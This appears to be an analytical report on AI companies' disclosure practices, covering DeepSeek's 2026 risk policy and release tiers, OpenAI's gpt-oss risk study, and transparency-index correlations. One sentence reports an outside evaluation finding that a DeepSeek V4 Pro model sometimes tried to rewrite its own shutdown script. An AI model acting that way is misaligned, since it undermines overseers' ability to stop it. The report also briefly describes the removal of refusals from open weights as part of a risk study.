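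DeepSeek had no public risk framework until 3 December 2026. According to Digitimes, the *South China Morning Post* cited unnamed sources who said that DeepSeek had privately completed an evaluation of severe risks, but its scope and timing remain unknown. Sarah Sun, who directs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, said that American companies publish such assessments partly to help raise money, while Chinese companies keep them quiet to avoid damaging market confidence.

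The new document is a 12-page public summary of DeepSeek's internal policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice singles out nearly the same four risks but adds nuclear and radiological weapons. European rules may have influenced DeepSeek, but ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) also points to a Chinese source, a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

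赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, an article in a Beijing newspaper, that DeepSeek tests what a model can do in each area, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Testing the model's inclination is more useful for loss of control than for cyberattacks, since a person who wants to attack a company can supply the intention.

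DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, so approval for one doesn't apply to the other. It tests downloadable models without the filters its hosted service uses, and few open-weight developers have published results from such a test. ChinaTechNews describes this testing as a requirement before any release of weights, but *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists it as a condition for the middle of three risk tiers, which would leave weaker models with less testing.

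DeepSeek assigns each model a tier in each of the four areas:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Can DeepSeek release the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Only with extra analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Only if analysis shows a documented safety margin |

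A model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tier. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after someone downloads the weights, and it will consider releasing the model in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can delay the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The main weakness is that the tiers depend on what other companies have released. If DeepSeek built a model slightly better at hacking than any open-weight rival, the model would start in L2. If Z.ai then published the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 without becoming any safer.

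A reasonable argument for this is that releasing a weaker model adds less danger if attackers can already download a stronger one. But each company could use the previous release to justify its own, and the total risk would still rise. DeepSeek partly addresses this by recording both how much risk a model adds and how much has built up, but it doesn't say what total would be too much.

An ethics committee of at least seven people supervises DeepSeek's risk management policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. A model's testers must be independent of those who manage its release, but the committee that approves the weights is mostly or entirely staff.

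### What DeepSeek promises to publish

DeepSeek says it will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card will describe the model's design, licence, intended uses and known limits, as well as the training data and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it. It will also confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the reasons for release.

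The policy's promises on safety are a bigger change than its promises on data. DeepSeek already publishes general descriptions of its training data, and another such description could satisfy the policy without naming any sources. But DeepSeek released R1 without safety results, so publishing a safety summary for every model at launch would be a clear improvement. This promise would also cover models too small to fall under SB 53 or Europe's systemic-risk rules.

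DeepSeek has already taken one step in this direction by commissioning Concordia AI to assess a version of V4 Pro. Concordia published the results on 25 November, including a finding that the model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script.

The policy lets DeepSeek keep a lot private. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins and relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. The public might therefore read that an L3 model's margin was sufficient without learning how large it was or how DeepSeek measured it. DeepSeek will publish technical reports only where it considers them appropriate. After a release, it will monitor public reports and research about its models, which should help it learn of incidents but doesn't commit it to disclosing them.

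刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will follow such self-imposed rules when safety conflicts with profit. The same doubt applies to closed developers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, is a useful comparison:

| | DeepSeek, December 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, loss of control | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
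| Thresholds | Comparison with other models | Descriptions of dangerous abilities |
| Public results | Summary in every model card | Scope and results of tests for major releases |
| Reasons for release | Yes | Yes |
| Private material | Full safety-margin analyses | Details withheld for safety or commercial reasons |

OpenAI's thresholds are easier for an outsider to apply. For example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and this threshold doesn't change when a competitor releases a stronger model. However, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It dropped persuasion from its main categories in 2025, so DeepSeek's policy is broader on manipulation.

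OpenAI and DeepSeek now promise to publish similar information about safety. Readers can compare OpenAI's promises with its long series of system cards, but DeepSeek has not yet released a model under its policy, and the word "summary" could mean anything from a page of scores to a sentence saying that the model passed.

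## Whether disclosure on one subject predicts disclosure on another

In the 2025 Stanford index, companies that disclose more about the sources of their training data also tend to disclose more about risks. That pattern depends heavily on three enterprise developers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer. Among the other ten companies, openness about data does not reliably predict openness about safety. Companies that release both open-weight and closed models generally follow similar disclosure practices for both, which suggests that publishing the weights has little effect on what else they disclose.

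### Thirteen companies, two scores

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to 1 (exactly together). A company can score up to 12 points on the Index for data acquisition and 5 for risks, so the percentages Wan and colleagues give for each company can be converted back into points.

The correlation is based on the product of two differences for each company, its data score minus the average (3.7) and its risk score minus the average (1.6). The product is positive if the company is above average on both subjects or below average on both, and negative if it is above average on one and below on the other.

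| Company | Data acquisition (of 12) | Risks (of 5) | Product of differences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 28.1 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 3 | 10.1 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Google | 4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | −1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Amazon | 2 | 2 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | −3.7 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
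| xAI | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 55.5. If scores with the same spread were perfectly correlated, the products would add up to 74.5. Dividing 55.5 by 74.5 gives a correlation of 0.74, which is high.

IBM accounts for half of the 55.5, and AI21 Labs accounts for another 18%. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, which scored zero on both subjects, together account for about a third. Leaving Writer aside, the products for the remaining seven companies add up to slightly less than zero. Those seven include all the large open-weight developers and all the leading closed ones.

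Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, the correlation falls to 0.37. Also removing the three companies that scored zero lowers it to −0.30, which would fit the idea that companies trade openness about data against openness about safety. But that result depends on OpenAI, which earned one point for data and three for risks. Without OpenAI, the correlation among the remaining six companies is close to zero.

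There are too few developers here for firm conclusions. Removing OpenAI from the group of ten would raise the correlation from 0.37 to 0.58. The ten are not a random sample of developers, but even if they were, the usual formula would put the true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.8.

### Safety subjects go together

The same calculation works for other subjects in the Index. The monitoring indicators are its closest measure of incident reporting, although most cover procedures rather than incidents.

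| Subjects compared | All 13 companies | Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data acquisition and risks | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Data acquisition and mitigations | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Data acquisition and monitoring | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Risks and mitigations | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Risks and monitoring | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A company's openness about risks predicts its openness about mitigations and monitoring well, even excluding the enterprise developers. Its openness about data is a much weaker predictor of all three. Part of the link between risks and mitigations comes from the scoring, because a company can't earn the point for matching its mitigations to its risks unless it has listed the risks. But that scoring rule doesn't explain the link between risks and monitoring, since a reward scheme for people who find flaws has little to do with test results.

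The Index has no separate indicator for dangerous-capability tests, so it can't show whether companies that publish ordinary safety tests also publish dangerous-capability tests. The release documents of DeepSeek and Moonshot reported refusal tests but no dangerous-capability results, which suggests that the link is weak.

Changes in companies' scores give some support to the idea that companies more open about one subject tend to be more open about others. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's scores fell by 8 points on upstream indicators, 13 on model indicators and 8 on downstream indicators, while IBM's rose by 12, 6 and 13. Both companies wrote their own reports in both years, so participation doesn't explain why their scores moved in opposite directions. Release strategy may have played a part, because IBM moved from a closed flagship model to an open-weight one, while Meta's was open-weight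 in both years. The Index team had rewritten most of the indicators for 2025, but it scored both companies on the same new ones.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss and its closed models

Comparing two models from the same company controls for many of the differences between companies. OpenAI provides the best pair, because it released the weights of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5, a closed model, two days later.

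OpenAI disclosed slightly more about how it built gpt-oss than about how it built its closed models. The model card describes a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" focused on science, coding and general knowledge. It also gives the architecture and the processor hours used for training. OpenAI's closed model o3 earned no points for computing power in the Index. For GPT-5, OpenAI listed the usual broad types of data, such as public web pages, material from partners and information from users. It named no datasets or websites for gpt-oss or GPT-5, so an author couldn't find out whether OpenAI had used a particular book.

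OpenAI disclosed at least as much about safety for gpt-oss as for its closed models. The model card covers refusals, attempts to get around safeguards, bias and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), a study of the worst that people might do with the weights.

The study was meant to inform the decision to release gpt-oss. Because attackers could remove the model's refusals, Wallace and colleagues also tested a version they had made as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

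OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both subjects. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.

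The released gpt-oss scored zero on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts on those questions, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, the altered model's improvement on the hardest set of challenges was too small to distinguish from chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

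Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Part of the researchers' reasoning was that, on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. They recognised that if developers relied on such comparisons alone, a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a big difference. DeepSeek's 2026 policy has a similar problem.

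OpenAI also published some results that were unflattering or inconvenient. On a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, both versions of gpt-oss did significantly better than the rival open-weight models, which means that the release made a new capability available to anyone who downloaded the weights. The researchers hadn't altered the rival models in the same way, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. They also warned that their small datasets and simple tools might have led them to underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve with gpt-oss.

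The study even contains one of OpenAI's more specific disclosures about training data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It hadn't made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. The researchers concluded that filtering was not an easy way to limit the model's ability in biology. They didn't name most of the affected datasets, but explaining this safety measure required them to disclose how OpenAI had changed the data.

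Publishing these numbers also let others interpret them differently. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the study as a reason for concern. Zhang reports that on one test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

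Publishing the weights therefore didn't make OpenAI disclose less about safety. It seems to have prompted an additional study. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave more weight to comparisons with existing models because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after release. But OpenAI had already been publishing system cards for years, so this pair can't show what a company without that habit would do.

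### Google, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta

Google and Alibaba also have pairs of models from around the same time, and Mistral has a rougher pair.

| Company | Open-weight model | Closed model | Training data | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Token count for Gemma only | More dangerous-capability results for Gemini, but weeks late |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Qwen3-Max | Token count for both, more on preparation for Qwen3 | No results for either at launch |
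| Mistral | Ministral 3 | Medium 3 | Very little for either | Very little for either |

Google's pair, Gemma 3 and Gemini, both released in March 2025, comes closest to fitting the popular claim. Google reported training the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens but gave no such figure for Gemini. It did not name the main data sources for either model. Islam and Zaman scored Gemma's disclosure about pretraining at 5 points out of 24 for the first two generations and 4 for the third, which puts Google slightly below average even among ordinary open-weight developers.

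Google's stated reasons for secrecy about Gemini help explain the difference. It told Wan and colleagues that computing power, combined with the number of parameters, could show competitors how it builds its models. Anyone can estimate the computing power used to train Gemma 3 by multiplying six by its 27 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens, which gives about 2.3 × 10^24 calculations. Google can't hide the parameter count once people have the weights, and rivals have less to gain from studying a small model that Google already gives away. The extra disclosure may therefore reflect Gemma's lower commercial value as much as its release strategy.

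Differences in capability also complicate the safety comparison. For Gemma 3, Google reported in words that the model knew little about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It eventually published much more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, and could reasonably run fewer tests on Gemma 3. However, in 2024 Google had published results on hacking and persuasion for Gemma 2, which was even weaker. Google released the weights of both Gemma models, so releasing the weights can't explain why it reported less for Gemma 3.

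Alibaba's disclosures hardly changed when it kept a model closed. It said it trained Qwen3-Max, a closed model launched in September 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, the same figure it gave for the open-weight Qwen3. It disclosed more about how it prepared the data for Qwen3, which had a full technical report, than for Qwen3-Max, which had only a short announcement. It published no safety results at the launch of either model.

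Mistral's score in the Index fell sharply after it closed its flagship, but it may have published little about how it built its models even before then. Islam and Zaman gave the Mistral 7B family, which included Mistral's open-weight flagship in the 2024 Index, only 1 point out of 24, and gave its newer open-weight release, Ministral 3, 3 points. They used stricter indicators than the Index and relied mostly on technical reports and related documents, whereas Mistral could give the Index team extra information in 2024.

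Meta's disclosures about both safety testing and training data became less specific while it continued to release weights. In 2024 it published trials with human participants that tested whether Llama 3 helped them with cyberattacks or with planning chemical and biological attacks. For Llama 4, in 2025, it described some dangerous-capability testing but gave no scores and released no technical report. On training data, Meta earned two of the 7 acquisition points that Islam and Zaman considered for Llama 1, one for Llama 2 and none for Llama 3.1.

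Since then, Meta has released both open and closed models. In August 2026, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer and released the closed Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). Both models appear in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns companies' model cards into trading cards, so Meta documents both kinds. But a small model for personal computers may need less safety testing than a flagship, so even a detailed comparison of the two model cards would not isolate the effect of releasing weights.

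### Customers, country, participation and the Frontier Model Forum

Of the several differences among the 13 companies in the Index, type of customer may matter more than release strategy. Wan and colleagues put IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon in the enterprise group because they sell access to their models through a programming interface but have no consumer app for them. These four averaged about five times as many upstream points as the other companies.

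Businesses have reason to ask about data and safety, because they take on some of the legal and practical risks of any model they build into a product. IBM appeals to this concern in its advertising by contrasting its Granite models with models trained on pirated data. Demand from enterprise customers could therefore explain why IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer score well on both subjects. But Amazon, which also sells to businesses, earned only 2 of the 12 points for data acquisition, and one company that declined to take part in the Index said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies.

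Separating the companies by type of customer shows that open-weight developers don't consistently disclose less about risks:

| Customers | Developers | Data acquisition | Risks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Businesses | Open-weight: IBM, AI21 Labs | 96% | 80% |
| Businesses | Closed: Amazon, Writer | 38% | 40% |
| Businesses and consumers | Open-weight: Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 10% |
| Businesses and consumers | Closed: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 13% | 28% |
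| Consumers | Open-weight: Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Consumers | Closed: Midjourney | 0% | 0% |

The open-weight developers disclose more about data than the closed ones in all three markets. They also disclose more about risks among companies that serve only businesses or only consumers, but less among those that serve both. With so few companies in each row, this doesn't prove that the type of customer changes the effect of releasing weights.

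Country is even harder to separate from release strategy. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the only two Chinese companies in the Index, both have open-weight flagship models, and they received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators. If each had satisfied its total number of indicators at random, they would have matched on about 59. Their similarity could come from Chinese regulation, a shared business culture or the choice to release weights, and the Index has no closed Chinese developer to help distinguish these explanations.

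Companies can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to country. Midjourney and xAI, both closed American developers, also match on 88 indicators, mostly because they disclose so little. The two American open-weight developers in the Index, IBM and Meta, have total scores of 95 and 31, so companies in the same country can clearly choose to disclose very different amounts.

The American companies' average lead is largest on downstream subjects, such as how people use the models and how companies supervise that use. Wan and colleagues, who all work in the United States, suggest that some of their indicators may reflect American assumptions. For example, a Chinese company might cooperate with its government in a way that the Index doesn't cover.

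Taking part in the Index affects the scores more directly, because companies could add unpublished facts to their own reports. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators, which include risks and mitigations, and 22% of the downstream indicators. Participation therefore probably distorts comparisons of data disclosure more than comparisons of safety disclosure.

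Companies' participation may also inflate the correlation of 0.74. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer wrote their own reports, so each had staff looking for information on every subject. Without those reports, the Index team might have found fewer of the three companies' disclosures about both data and risks. But the companies that took part may instead be more open. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

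Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, may be another explanation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are members, and they ranked fourth to eighth of the 13 companies. As a group, they disclosed much less than the other companies about how they built their models, and slightly more about what happens after release. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one.

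Meta is the only one of the five with an open-weight flagship. Any two of the other four have the same score on at least 75 indicators, while Meta matches each of them on 65 to 68. Meta earned 4 points for data acquisition, compared with an average of 2.5 for the other four. It earned 1 point for risks, compared with an average of 2.25, and none for mitigations, compared with 3.25. These scores fit the popular claim, but Meta is also the only one of the five in the Index's consumer category, and it disclosed much more in 2024, when its flagship was also open-weight.

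After comparing these groups, Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The contrast between IBM and Meta supports this. Company priorities don't fully explain the results, though, because they may depend on a company's customers or lawyers.

### The closest comparisons

To separate these explanations statistically, researchers would need many companies that differed in only one respect. The Index classifies companies by two release strategies, three types of customer, and whether they have American headquarters, participated, and belong to the Forum. These categories allow 48 combinations, but the 13 companies cover only 11 of them, so a statistical model would have to extrapolate what companies in the other 37 would disclose.

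Two closed developers have open-weight counterparts that match them on all four of the other characteristics. IBM and Writer are both American enterprise developers that wrote their own reports and don't belong to the Forum. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are all based outside the United States, serve both businesses and consumers, did not write reports and don't belong to the Forum.

| Points earned | IBM (open-weight) | Writer (closed) | Alibaba (open-weight) | DeepSeek (open-weight) | Mistral (closed) |
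|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data acquisition (of 12) | 12 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Data properties (of 5) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Risks (of 5) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mitigations (of 5) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring (of 7) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In both comparisons, the open-weight developers disclose more about data. On safety, IBM discloses more than Writer in every area, while Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose about as much as Mistral on risks and mitigations and less on monitoring. The IBM result, together with the similar disclosure on risks in the other comparison, suggests that releasing weights does not reliably make companies disclose less about safety testing.

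These matches are still rough because China and France have little in common as places to build AI, and IBM is an outlier in any group. The Mistral comparison also depends on very low scores, so one or two more points for Mistral would change it.

The same-company pairs are better evidence, especially gpt-oss and GPT-5, which were released in the same week. But companies usually keep their strongest models closed, so an open-weight model may get fewer safety tests because it is less capable rather than because it is open. This probably affects Google's pair most. It makes OpenAI's pair more striking, because OpenAI published an additional risk study for gpt-oss even though the model was weaker than the company's best closed ones.

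In these pairs, the open-weight models come with more detail about their design, and sometimes about the size or preparation of their training data, but not with a useful list of sources. Mozilla also found in August 2026 that none of the 16 notable open releases it checked included the detailed account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Across the pairs, developers did not consistently disclose less about safety for the open-weight model. OpenAI published more for its open-weight model, Google published less for its own, which was much weaker than its closed model, and Alibaba launched both of its models without safety results. Alibaba's pair is the most relevant to the large open-weight developers, and it suggests that keeping Qwen3's weights private would not by itself have led Alibaba to publish safety results.
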